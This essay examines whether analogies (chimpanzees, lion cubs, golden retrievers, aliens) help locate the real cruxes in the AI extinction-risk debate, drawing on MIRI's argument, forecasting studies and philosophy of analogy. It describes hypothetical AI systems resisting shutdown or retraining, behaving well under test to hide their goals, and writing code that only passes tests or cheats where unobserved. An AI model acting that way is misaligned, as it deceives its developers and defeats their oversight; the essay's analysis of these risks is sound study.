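# Whether analogies clarify or obscure the disagreement over AI existential risk

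## The case for AI extinction risk and how an argument by analogy works

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Proponents argue that this risk is high, while sceptics argue that it is low or unproven. Proponents often compare advanced AI to humans among the apes, to the products of evolution, or to a strong civilisation meeting a weak one. Sceptics reply that the cases differ or offer comparisons of their own. Proponents can also state their argument without analogies, and stating it that way first makes it easier to see what an analogy adds.

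### The argument in three claims

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. It has three parts:

- The capability claim: AI will become far more capable than people.
- The goals claim: such an AI will pursue goals that its makers did not intend (misalignment).
- The control claim: people will not be able to correct it or stop it.

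*The Problem*, published in February 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, gives a full version of the case. In support of the capability claim, MIRI argues that computers have rarely stayed at the human level for long after taking over a task. Within a year, AI went from never having won a Go match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. MIRI also expects AI to speed up AI research, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner. But Go is a closed game with a clear score, and progress in the physical world often has to wait for experiments. MIRI concedes that a civilisation thinking 10,000 times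 faster than ours would not necessarily develop technology 10,000 times faster, but expects it to find ways of needing fewer tests.

The claim about goals rests on how developers build AI systems. They train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce error, rather than writing its goals line by line. These adjustments respond to what the network does. MIRI argues that developers have no method for giving the network a particular goal or for checking that the network has it. Training is more likely to leave the system with a proxy, a goal that went along with success in training but later diverges from it. A system may answer an ethics test exactly as its developers want without holding the values its answers express.

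The control claim starts from the premise that an AI is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, keeps that goal and has more resources. People who try to switch it off or retrain it then stand in the way. A system that can plan also has a reason to behave well until resistance would work, so good behaviour under test is weak evidence of good goals. *The Problem* adds that a failure with a superintelligence might leave nobody to try again. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), a proponent's premise-by-premise version of the argument, sets a stricter condition. It requires that a wide variety of goals favour strategies that kill everyone, given the opportunity, and not just that most goals give an AI some reason to gather power.

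The conclusion needs all three claims, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each claim a chance of one half, assuming the ones before it, gets 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction, without an aggressive policy response soon, at "upward of 90%". Holding that figure consistently requires giving each claim at least 90%. Two people with very different estimates of extinction risk may therefore disagree about only one of the claims.

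The best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. They put the case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). Other proponents are less certain. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has given a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and in April 2024 put the existential threat at more than 50 per cent. The sceptics, who do not all reject the same claim, include Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; the economist Robin Hanson; and the AI researcher François Chollet, to whom Yudkowsky wrote a long reply in 2017.

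MIRI lists "overreliance on analogies" among the common errors in thinking about AI risk, because people compare AI to something familiar instead of modeling it on its own terms. Yet MIRI's *The Problem* compares a trained AI to a tamed tiger, and humans in an AI economy to the horses that cars displaced. Since even writers who distrust analogies use them, it helps to know what a sound one requires.

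### The form of an argument by analogy

An argument by analogy reasons from a familiar case, the source, to the case in question, the target. In its simplest form it runs:

- The source has features A and B, and it also has C.
- The target has A and B.
- So the target probably has C.

An argument by analogy can have true premises and a false conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for separating good analogical arguments from bad ones. Counting similarities is not enough. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Everything bears the relation to itself, the relation holds in both directions, and if A bears it to B and B bears it to C, then A bears it to C. Swans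 of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too.

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, proposed in 1966 that people lay such arguments out in two columns, one for each case. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, which is about whether humans live on the Moon. The Earth and the Moon are both spherical, and known similarities like this one make up the positive analogy. Known differences, such as the Earth having an atmosphere and the Moon having none, make up the negative analogy. The Earth's column also lists humans, and the Moon's column has a question mark in that row. Features of the source (here, the Earth) that may or may not hold in the target (the Moon) form the neutral analogy, and the argument's conclusion always comes from these.

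Each row of Hesse's table shows a similarity or difference between the two cases. Each column shows how the features of one case are related, and Hesse required these relations to be causal. For example, human life on Earth depends on air but not on the planet's round shape. Because the Moon has no atmosphere, its similarities to Earth don't support the inference that people live there, and adding more similarities, such as sunlight or a rocky surface, wouldn't change this.

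In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) drew a related distinction between the features of things and the relations among them. In her example, a battery is like a reservoir because both store potential energy and release it to provide power. It does not matter to the analogy that both tend to be cylindrical or that they differ in size. Some relations also matter more than others. When physicists compared the atom to the solar system, they carried over "the sun is more massive than the planet" to the nucleus and the electron, but not "the sun is hotter than the planet." Mass is connected to distance, attraction and orbit, so that changing one changes the others, whereas heat is not part of that system.

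People do not reliably think of comparisons that share a situation's underlying structure. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants were asked to make a persuasive case about a new situation whose structure matched that of a popular film they had seen. Seventy per cent drew on the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 per cent when it did not. An analogy may therefore come quickly to mind in a debate because of a surface resemblance.

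Shared structure is only a rough guide to whether an analogy supports its conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, which was probably warmer. But cold makes life less likely, so ancient Mars is the better place to expect it despite the weaker resemblance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show that one must ask whether each shared feature supports the conclusion or counts against it.

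Paul Bartha, a philosopher of science, builds his account on that question. He sets two conditions. First, the source must have a clear connection between the shared features and C. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so one might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Boxes differ from rectangles in many ways, and to find the differences that matter, Bartha would have us check whether the proof about rectangles uses anything that boxes lack.

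A disanalogy is any difference between source and target. Every analogy has some, since otherwise the two cases would be the same. A disanalogy refutes the inference only if it breaks the connection between the shared features and C, and even then the conclusion could still be true. For example, if the proof about rectangles didn't carry over to boxes, the cube could still have the largest volume, but someone would have to show it another way.

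In *Learning from Learning Machines*, LaCroix and Bengio (2020) applied this method to AI. They listed what machine-learning systems share with companies and other economic entities, such as optimising some reward under constraints, and concluded that loosely specified rules, which work well in machine learning, may also work well in economic regulation. They judged the argument strong but acknowledged that they had listed no differences, so the part of the table where a damaging disanalogy would appear is empty.

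### A small example: chimpanzees, humans and AI

Probably the shortest analogy in the debate goes like this: humans outcompeted chimpanzees, so a smarter AI could outcompete humans. Clearer Thinking's *Why don't chimps run the world?* (2023) gives a popular version that names the connection. Chimpanzees are stronger than people and run faster, so human power over the world must come from something else, namely intelligence, learning and coordination. If AI were better than people at all three, people might find themselves in the chimpanzees' position. In Hesse's columns the argument looks like this:

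| | Source: humans and chimpanzees | Target: AI and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Humans are better at reasoning, learning and coordinating | AI would be better at reasoning, learning and coordinating |
| Negative analogy | Chimpanzees did not make humans, and have no science | Humans make AI, and have science |
| Neutral analogy | Humans largely decide what happens to chimpanzees | Would AI decide what happens to humans? |

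The top right-hand entry is a supposition, since no such AI yet exists alongside humans as humans do alongside chimpanzees. The analogy therefore cannot show that AI will get that far ahead, but it does suggest how much of an advantage greater capability would give. The conclusion is also modest, since "could outcompete" needs less support than "will outcompete", and one case is weak support for the stronger wording.

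*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argues further that humans and chimpanzees are a sample of one, and that there are other pairs of animals to look at. Chimpanzees share territory with leopards, for example, and leopards prey on them even though chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent. So a lead in intelligence does not bring dominance at every level, and the human case must have involved something more.

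In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding (2020), a writer sceptical of a sudden AI takeover, argues that humans drew ahead of chimpanzees through symbolic language and through technology that each generation improves. He thinks no other species can repeat these steps, because both went from nothing to something. Moreover, most of the distance opened up between early and modern humans, through culture. Early humans presumably had a roughly similar potential to learn science, but they had no science. If this is right, superior brains are not enough to explain human control of the planet, and the connection that the analogy relies on is weaker than it looks. The negative row of the table then contains an important disanalogy, which is that humans, unlike chimpanzees, already have language and science.

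Vinding supports this with chess, where he finds the human range surprisingly wide. About 2,500 points on the Elo rating scale separate a beginner from the best human player, and by the estimate he cites only about 700 separate that player from the best possible machine. But his figures can also support the other side, because a 700-point gap leaves the weaker player with a winning percentage of about 1.5. A machine could be fairly near the human champion on the scale and still win almost every time.

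A proponent can also accept Vinding's account of history and deny that it settles the matter. An AI that learns from human writing starts with human language and science, and MIRI expects it to run as many copies at great speed, which would make it more like a culture of its own than a single clever brain. The two sides then disagree about whether an AI would have any further advantage large enough to give it control over a civilisation that also has language and science, a question that no longer depends on the comparison with chimpanzees.

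That is a crux, a claim that would change your conclusion if you changed your mind about it. People can find one without an analogy. A reader commenting on *The problem* on the forum LessWrong wrote that three years of working with near-human AI, before it became obviously superintelligent, would make a takeover look three times less likely. Evidence about how long that period will last would be useful to anyone who reasons this way.

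A dispute over fit is an argument about whether the source and target of an analogy are alike, rather than about the claim the analogy was meant to support. Suppose a sceptic replies to the chimpanzee comparison that chimpanzees never designed humans. The proponent answers that developers do not really design an AI either, since training shapes it in ways they do not foresee. They could argue at length about what counts as design without addressing whether a large lead in capability would bring control. The sceptic's remark may well matter, because makers can test and adjust what they make. To show that it does, the sceptic has to explain how testing and adjusting would stop a more capable AI from getting its way. That explanation would be a claim about AI, which the two could examine directly.

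Whether or not the chimpanzee comparison supports the claim about capability, it has no bearing on the claim about goals. Chimpanzees fare badly where people want their forests and better where people choose to protect them, so their fate depends on what humans want as well as on what humans can do. A superintelligence with the goals its makers intended could have the same lead over people and use it for their benefit. Proponents support the claim about goals with a different analogy, between AI training and human evolution. The question is whether this analogy and the others in the debate help the two sides find the claims they disagree about, chiefly what goals trained AI systems will have and how capable they will be, or draw them into disputes over how well the analogies fit.

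## The claims that divide the two sides

To judge whether an analogy leads two people towards their real disagreement, we first have to identify that disagreement without relying on the analogy. If both people assign a probability to each of the three claims (capability, goals and control), simple arithmetic will show where they disagree. Few people do this, so researchers have instead analysed what people say about AI risk and asked forecasters what would change their minds.

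### An invented example

Suppose a proponent and a sceptic give the following probabilities. The figures are invented, and each is conditional on the claims to its left being true.

| | Capability | Goals | Control | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proponent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Sceptic | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Sceptic with the proponent's capability figure | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0225 |
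| Sceptic with the proponent's goals figure | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Sceptic with the proponent's control figure | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.036 |

The claim about goals divides the two sides most. The proponent's estimate of the risk is about 32 times the sceptic's, and goals account for a factor of 16, compared with 1.8 for control and 1.125 for capability. A proponent who adopted the sceptic's figure for goals would lower their estimate from 0.65 to about 0.04.

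If the chimpanzee analogy brought the sceptic into full agreement with the proponent about capability, the sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise by only a quarter of a percentage point. With other numbers, the crux would be different. A sceptic who thought misaligned goals likely but superintelligence very unlikely, for example, would have good reason to discuss capability first.

### What podcast guests disagree about

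Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the points of disagreement in the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview programme that has hosted many AI researchers and executives. They used 491 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI and broke it down into conclusions and premises, and a third model compared the results and produced the final version. The models also added premises that guests relied on but did not state.

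Each premise got one of five labels:

- Definitional: what a term covers, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's view that claims nobody can test are not science.
- Factual: what is or was the case, such as the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine.
- Forecast: what will happen, such as Yann LeCun's expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually.
- Causal: what leads to what, such as LeCun's claim that a personal AI assistant would block manipulative messages from other AIs, as a spam filter does.
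- Evaluative: what is good, bad or worth doing, such as Andreessen's principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof.

On existential risk the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, and judged that in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs nobody could hold both. For each of these pairs they listed the conflicting premises and picked out the roots, meaning conflicts that do not depend on any other conflict in the pair. If people disagreed about everything they mentioned in equal measure, each type's share of the roots would match its share of the premises. It did not:

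| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements concern how AI will develop and what will cause what. The guests rarely differ over whether extinction would be bad, and they differ over present facts less often than one might expect. Koçak and colleagues sum up the dispute as design versus emergence: whether AI is an artefact whose behaviour its makers can foresee, or a process whose abilities and failures will exceed what they can foresee. The optimists do not all dispute the same claim. Their most common argument, made by ten guests, is that no credible near-term path to superintelligence exists. Another five disputed the claim about goals, arguing that AI has no evolved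 drives and so no motive to do harm.

Two of the guests used opposing analogies. LeCun compared AI to the turbojet, which became safer as engineers improved its design over decades, though they never had a general theory of safe engines. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, compared permanent control of it to a perpetual motion machine. In the models' analysis, the clash between these analogies is a disagreement but not a root, because it stems from a forecast about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. If it does, engineers can refine AI much as they refined engines, but otherwise the turbojet's history is little help, however well the two men understand it.

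But the models did class another disagreement as a root, and it is itself about a comparison. LeCun said that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in history, and Yampolskiy replied that an existential failure allows no second chance. Whether the historical pattern extends to AI therefore depends on whether people could recover from a serious failure. The models listed whether good AIs could defeat rogue ones as a separate root, but they set it against the same premise of Yampolskiy's, so one could reasonably count the two as a single disagreement about recovery.

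Models assigned the labels, such as "root", and their judgements are less reliable than the percentages suggest. On existential risk, the first two models both agreed with the final division into roots and dependent disagreements in 72.5% of cases. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check the comparisons between speakers. None of the five labels is for analogies. When a model described one disagreement as "analogical", the researchers reclassified it as causal, so the totals don't show how often guests argued over a comparison. The guests were also talking to the host, not to one another, so nobody knows which disagreements they would have resolved by talking to each other.

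### What would change forecasters' minds

We cannot tell from a premise's type how far it would move anyone's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, tried to measure this in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests), and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. Over eight weeks the two groups read, argued online and met in one-to-one video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

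The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously, which had little to do with the sceptics' arguments.

The project defined catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. Permanent rule by AI over a large surviving population would not have counted, although this report treats it as an existential risk. The definition explains only some of the gap, because the groups also gave very different probabilities that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, with medians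 of 1% and 32%.

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes whose answers would be known by 2030, and forecasters gave estimates on the most promising ones. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by combining how much each answer would change a person's estimate of the risk with how likely that person thought the answer was. In their illustration, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will show the ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate rises to 28%, and if not, it falls to 15.7%. By the project's standards, that was a good question. A second score measured whether the answer would bring two people's estimates closer together.

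The question that would narrow the gap most was similar to Alice's. It was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could replicate on its own, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would shrink the expected gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. Some popular topics did worse. Knowing whether AI had sped up American economic growth by 2030 would have made no difference for the median member of either group.

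The five per cent figure could hardly be large for someone who starts near zero. The median sceptic said that a positive finding by METR would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, and gave that finding a 1% chance. A person at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than one chance in ten of ending up at 1%, because one-tenth of 1% is 0.1%. The same limit applies to the invented sceptic, who would move from 0.02 to 0.32 if they adopted the proponent's view of goals, but can give at most a one-in-sixteen chance of ever adopting it. A claim can therefore be the crux between two people even though neither expects to change their mind about it. The project also scored its questions one at a time, so its results cannot show how far several surprises together would have moved anyone.

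The two groups also had different cruxes. The concerned group's median would be 6% if respected researchers on alignment (the work of giving AI the goals its makers intend) changed their minds about the risk, and 32% if they did not. The sceptics' median would stay at 0.1% either way. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds, so each group would apparently learn most from the people it already trusts.

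Misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as that group did itself. If analogies help mainly by explaining unfamiliar arguments, these 22 people had little left to gain from them. Analogies might still be quite useful to a general audience that has not spent weeks on the subject.

The groups agreed more than you would expect from their headline figures. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, including mass death or widespread misery, was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human ability, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be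 to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Asked when AI would have as much power over humans as humans had over other species, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450.

The researchers found a broader difference behind these. The sceptics tended to start from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments without real cases to back them. The concerned group started from the record of more intelligent species, above all humans, driving less intelligent ones to extinction. They used the comparison with other animals as part of their reasoning, not merely to explain it. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out after humans arose. So a fact about the case an analogy draws on can change a forecast, though this happened to one person out of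 22.

The project grew out of a larger forecasting tournament in 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in that tournament had also failed to move either side much. Later work has not settled which group to trust. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. The superforecasters expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This is a reason to doubt slow forecasts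 of capability, but it is not evidence about what goals such systems will have.

### Stated and unstated premises

Another way to find a crux is to reconstruct one side's argument and look for steps that its authors treat as obvious. The magazine The Argument did this for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a review, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* The reviewer, who agrees with about half of the book, finds three premises that it defends at length:

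- A superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to.
- It would almost certainly want something that destroys humanity as a side effect.
- All existing plans to prevent this will fail.

Two more run through the book with hardly any defence:

- Nobody can build a superintelligence in the near term without giving it the power to form and pursue long-term goals of its own.
- Waiting for further warning signs makes no sense, because there have been plenty already.

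The reviewer thinks that most of the intelligent disagreement with the book is about long-term goals. Critics imagine a much better version of ChatGPT that answers questions superbly and has no goals beyond that. Few of them imagine building a hostile superintelligence and then outwitting it. The reviewer does not endorse this view, and points out that companies are already building agents that act on their own and want these agents to do the work of employees.

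The analogies that the review discusses at most length are about whether a superintelligence could defeat us, which the reviewer had never doubted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to a modern army facing one from the 1800s, and to humanity's power over other animals. The reviewer prefers a comparison with parents, whose five-year-olds cannot trick them or lock them up. The reviewer notes that the animal comparison sets all of humanity against other species, which raises the question of whether there would be one superintelligence or many, and whether they would cooperate. Comparing a single parent with a single child avoids that problem. But better analogies for a superintelligence's power would not help anyone who doubts that it must have long-term goals.

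According to the reviewer, Yudkowsky uses a different comparison to argue against waiting: if a plane has a 50-50 chance of crashing, you ground it first and run the tests afterwards. Someone who accepts this rule about what to do at a given level of risk still needs a reason to think the risk from AI is that high. Some of the forecasting project's sceptics would even have agreed with the rule, since they called a 1% risk far too high. Waiting is a mistake if a laboratory could reach superintelligence almost overnight, before clearer evidence came in, but the reviewer found the claim of such a sudden leap the weakest part of the book's case.

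### Candidate cruxes

Some public disputes about AI risk are about where attention should go, not how large the risk is. Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is doing now. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out this argument as premises about hype, investment and the influence of technology executives. They found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the rise in investment, for which the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. But a person could accept the critics' conclusion without changing any of the three probabilities.

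The following claims would change them:

- Speed: whether AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for people to learn from smaller failures.
- Long-term goals: whether a superintelligence must have goals of its own, or could simply answer questions and carry out limited tasks.
- Training: how often the methods developers use will produce goals that would lead to disaster if a very capable system pursued them.
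- Recovery: whether people, perhaps with the help of other AIs, could contain a system that had gone wrong, or whether the first serious failure would be the last.
- Warning: whether clear evidence of danger will come early enough, and whether governments and companies will act on it.
- Background expectations: whether new technology normally changes the world slowly enough for people to fix problems as they arise, and how far to trust a theoretical argument that AI will be an exception.

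Background expectations may underlie several of the others. Someone who expects slow change has a reason to expect gradual progress, early warnings and time to recover, so the three probabilities in the invented example would change together. If a single change of outlook led the sceptic to adopt the proponent's figures on all three claims, the estimate would rise from 0.02 to 0.65, and nobody could have learned why from a debate about one claim on its own.

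## The objection that analogies work as intuition pumps

A vivid analogy can change someone's overall view of AI, and so their estimates of its capability, its goals and whether people can control it, without giving them a reason to change those estimates. People who worry about this often dismiss such analogies as intuition pumps. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who liked intuition pumps, coined the term for stories or thought experiments designed to draw out a particular intuition.

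### Dennett's term and his test

Dennett first used the term against the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes it, Searle imagines himself alone in a room, following a computer program that tells him how to respond to Chinese characters slipped under the door. He understands no Chinese, but his replies convince the people outside that a Chinese speaker is inside. Searle concluded that a computer running such a program might appear to understand language without understanding it.

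Dennett (1980), in *The milk of human intentionality*, replied that Searle's thought experiment was an intuition pump. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, an online essay that collects his main passages on the subject, quotes him saying in the same reply that he loved to use intuition pumps himself. He thought them good for persuading and teaching, but objected that Searle's example relied on a misleading presentation for its effect. Dennett (1996), in *Intuition Pumps*, admitted that his first use of the term was derogatory, but he also counted Plato's cave and Hobbes's state of nature as intuition pumps and called such stories the real legacy of philosophy. By 2013 he described some as excellent, some as dubious and only a few as deceptive.

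Calling an analogy an intuition pump does not refute it. For Dennett, an intuition pump is a story, not an argument. It gets people to see something, but they still need an argument to check whether they are right. In an interview with Five Books, he said that arguments play "a background policing role".

In *Quining Qualia* (1988), Dennett used fifteen intuition pumps to attack the idea of qualia, the private ways things seem to each of us, and said that the first two were misleading and should be thrown out. In one of those two, he watches someone happily eat cauliflower, the smell of which makes him queasy, and it seems obvious that it must taste different to that person, which assumes a "way it tastes" separable from the liking, the queasiness and every other reaction. Dennett countered such intuitions with more stories. In one, you wake up after secret brain surgery and the grass looks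 red. The surgeon might have changed your experience of colour, or might instead have altered the memories with which you compare today's colours. You would be equally surprised either way, so you could not tell from your surprise which operation you had.

Dennett took his test for a suspicious story from the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter, who advised people to "turn all the knobs", changing the story's details one at a time to see whether the intuition remains. If it disappears after a change that looks irrelevant, that detail was producing it. In 1981 the two men identified five knobs on Searle's Chinese room: what the system is made of, how accurately it computes, how big it is, who is inside and how fast they work. Dennett later stressed another, the level at which one describes the system. One man with some bits of paper plainly does not understand Chinese, but it is less obvious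 that nothing does once you consider the whole system and everything a program would have to do to hold a conversation. Dennett concluded that Searle's story could not prove that computers will never understand, though he did not think this proved that they can.

Even the wording of a thought experiment can matter. In a commentary, Hofstadter misquoted Searle's "bits of paper" as "a few slips", and Searle complained that this completely misrepresented his argument. Dennett answered that if so small a change can determine whether a thought experiment works, people ought to know that before they trust it.

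But a changed intuition is not always a bad sign. A story about leaving a small child beside a pond is less alarming if the pond is dry, and that is not a flaw in the story. Changing the details shows which ones matter. To assess an analogy, one then has to ask whether the target shares them.

### The chimpanzee, the lion cub and the golden retriever

A good test case is a comparison from 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, a podcast interview recorded in March 2023. Cotra, who worked on AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, had heard on a programme about art that training an AI is like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. However charming the animal is and however well you raise it, it could still tear your face off as an adult. Cotra recalled stories of primatologists who took baby chimpanzees into their homes and lived with them for years,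 until something frightened the animal and it killed the person who had raised it.

Later in the interview she narrowed the point. A chimpanzee or a lion probably understands physical objects much as people do, but it has impulses that people do not share. She expects AI systems to understand very well what humans mean, but she worries about what the systems themselves will want.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, asked why Cotra had chosen a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been just as valid. The table varies the animal and three other details.

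| Detail | Changed story | Is the adult animal still dangerous? | Matching question about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | A golden retriever | Hardly | Does training shape what an AI wants, or only how it behaves? |
| Strength | A chimpanzee that stays as weak as a kitten | No, though it may bite | Will AI become far more capable than people? |
| Upbringing | A cruel owner | Yes, probably more so | How much does careful training help? |
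| Charm | An ugly, bad-tempered cub | Yes | None, though a charming animal makes its owner less careful |

Strength matters, but nobody needs a chimpanzee to see that a weak AI is less dangerous than a strong one. The species tells us more. A chimpanzee and a retriever can grow up in the same loving home and turn out differently, because of what each inherited before anyone began to raise it. Retrievers descend from generations of dogs that people chose for behaving well around people. Barnett made this point in the discussion under his post: researchers do not generally breed chimpanzees, whereas gradient descent selects AIs for good behaviour. (A reader had objected that people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species.)

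Cotra had come close to saying the same. She rejected a comparison between AI and Google Maps because people write the code of Google Maps deliberately, and said that making an AI feels more like "breeding or raising" an animal. But the chimpanzee's owner only raises it, while the retriever has also been shaped by breeders. Anyone who relies on the chimpanzee has therefore already assumed that training does not shape an AI's motives, and anyone who relies on the retriever has assumed that it does. The change of verdict shows that they disagree about the effect of training, but not which of them is right.

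Selecting for good behaviour may also work less well on AI than it did on dogs because, as MIRI argues, an AI may behave well under test whatever its goals are. Cotra illustrates this problem without mentioning animals in the published highlights of the 80,000 Hours interview, *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*. In the example, developers ask an AI to write some code and check the result with a set of tests. The AI writes code that does nothing except pass those tests, and the developers reward it. When they later notice that the code does not work, they penalise the AI, which then writes the code properly. It may have lost the tendency to cheat or learned to cheat only where nobody will notice, and the new code would look the same in both cases.

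Cotra said that some people expect the good outcome because they picture a child who occasionally gets away with eating sweets but whose parents usually notice. The child comes to feel that deceiving people isn't worthwhile, and still feels this as an adult who could easily get away with it. Others think that if developers reward the wrong thing even once in 10,000 times, a model that exploits their mistakes will do better than an honest one. She said that these views lead to very different estimates of risk, and she wanted much better experiments to decide between them. The analogies to the chimpanzee and the child have served their purpose by this point, and the remaining question is how often training produces dangerous goals.

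### Barnett's case against most AI risk analogies

"Against most AI risk analogies," which Barnett published in January 2024, collects ten comparisons, most of them by well-known people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likened building AI to inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves, the journalist Ezra Klein likened it to summoning creatures through a portal, and Geoffrey Hinton likened AI to nuclear weapons. Barnett agrees that many of these analogies can be useful, but he objects to relying on them as arguments, for three reasons.

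One objection is that listeners mistake a comparison for a model of how AI works, even if the speaker did not intend it as one, and come away with a picture that is detailed but false. A list of quotations is not evidence for this, because it shows only what speakers say, not what listeners conclude. The quotations also vary in how detailed a picture they suggest. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, said that predicting AI is like trying to work out how octopuses will behave before any exist, when you can study only their ancestor, the sea snail. A listener who took this literally would conclude that nobody knows much about future AI, rather than form a detailed picture of it.

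The complaint fits the comparison with aliens better. In the comments, Barnett listed what he associates with the word "alien": beings that share no history with us, beings that lack our concepts, and a Hollywood species bent on something like extermination. A speaker who means only that AI will be hard to predict may lead a listener to assume all of this. Yet an AI trained on human writing probably shares most human concepts, as Cotra said, and whether it would be hostile is in dispute. Dennett's rule of thumb was that a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality. By that rule, the comparison with aliens is less useful than the one with chimpanzees, which exist and which people have tried raising.

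Barnett also argues that reasoning from these analogies is unreliable because the likenesses are shallow. That is too strong as a general rule. A battery is not much like a reservoir either, but comparing them still explains something. An analogy only needs the relation behind its conclusion to hold in both cases. In the chimpanzee analogy, the relation is that a young animal's good behaviour does not guarantee good behaviour once it is strong. Barnett accepts that this analogy and the one with human evolution convey the logical possibility of misalignment, but says they do not convey its plausibility.

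He is right about plausibility. An animal that turned on the person who raised it shows that such a thing is possible, but not how likely it is elsewhere. A proponent who gives the goals claim a probability of 80 or 90 per cent needs much more evidence than that.

Barnett's remaining reason is that speakers choose images for their effect. He suspects that Cotra did not mention a golden retriever because it would have undermined her thesis. The evidence for this is weak. She was repeating someone else's comparison, she and Wiblin went straight on to discuss the view that AI is a tool, and elsewhere in the interview she treated the comparison with raising a child fairly. When someone made a similar defence, Barnett replied that Google Maps was too easy a target, because informed optimists such as Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Robin Hanson do not think of AI that way.

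But a speaker can unintentionally mislead people through the choice of examples. One case is enough to show that something can happen, but showing that it is likely also requires counting the cases in which it did not happen. An audience that hears about lions and chimpanzees but never about dogs cannot count those cases.

Barnett describes three things that analogies are good for:

- They can explain a new concept.
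- They can give people a picture of something, or of how the speaker sees it.
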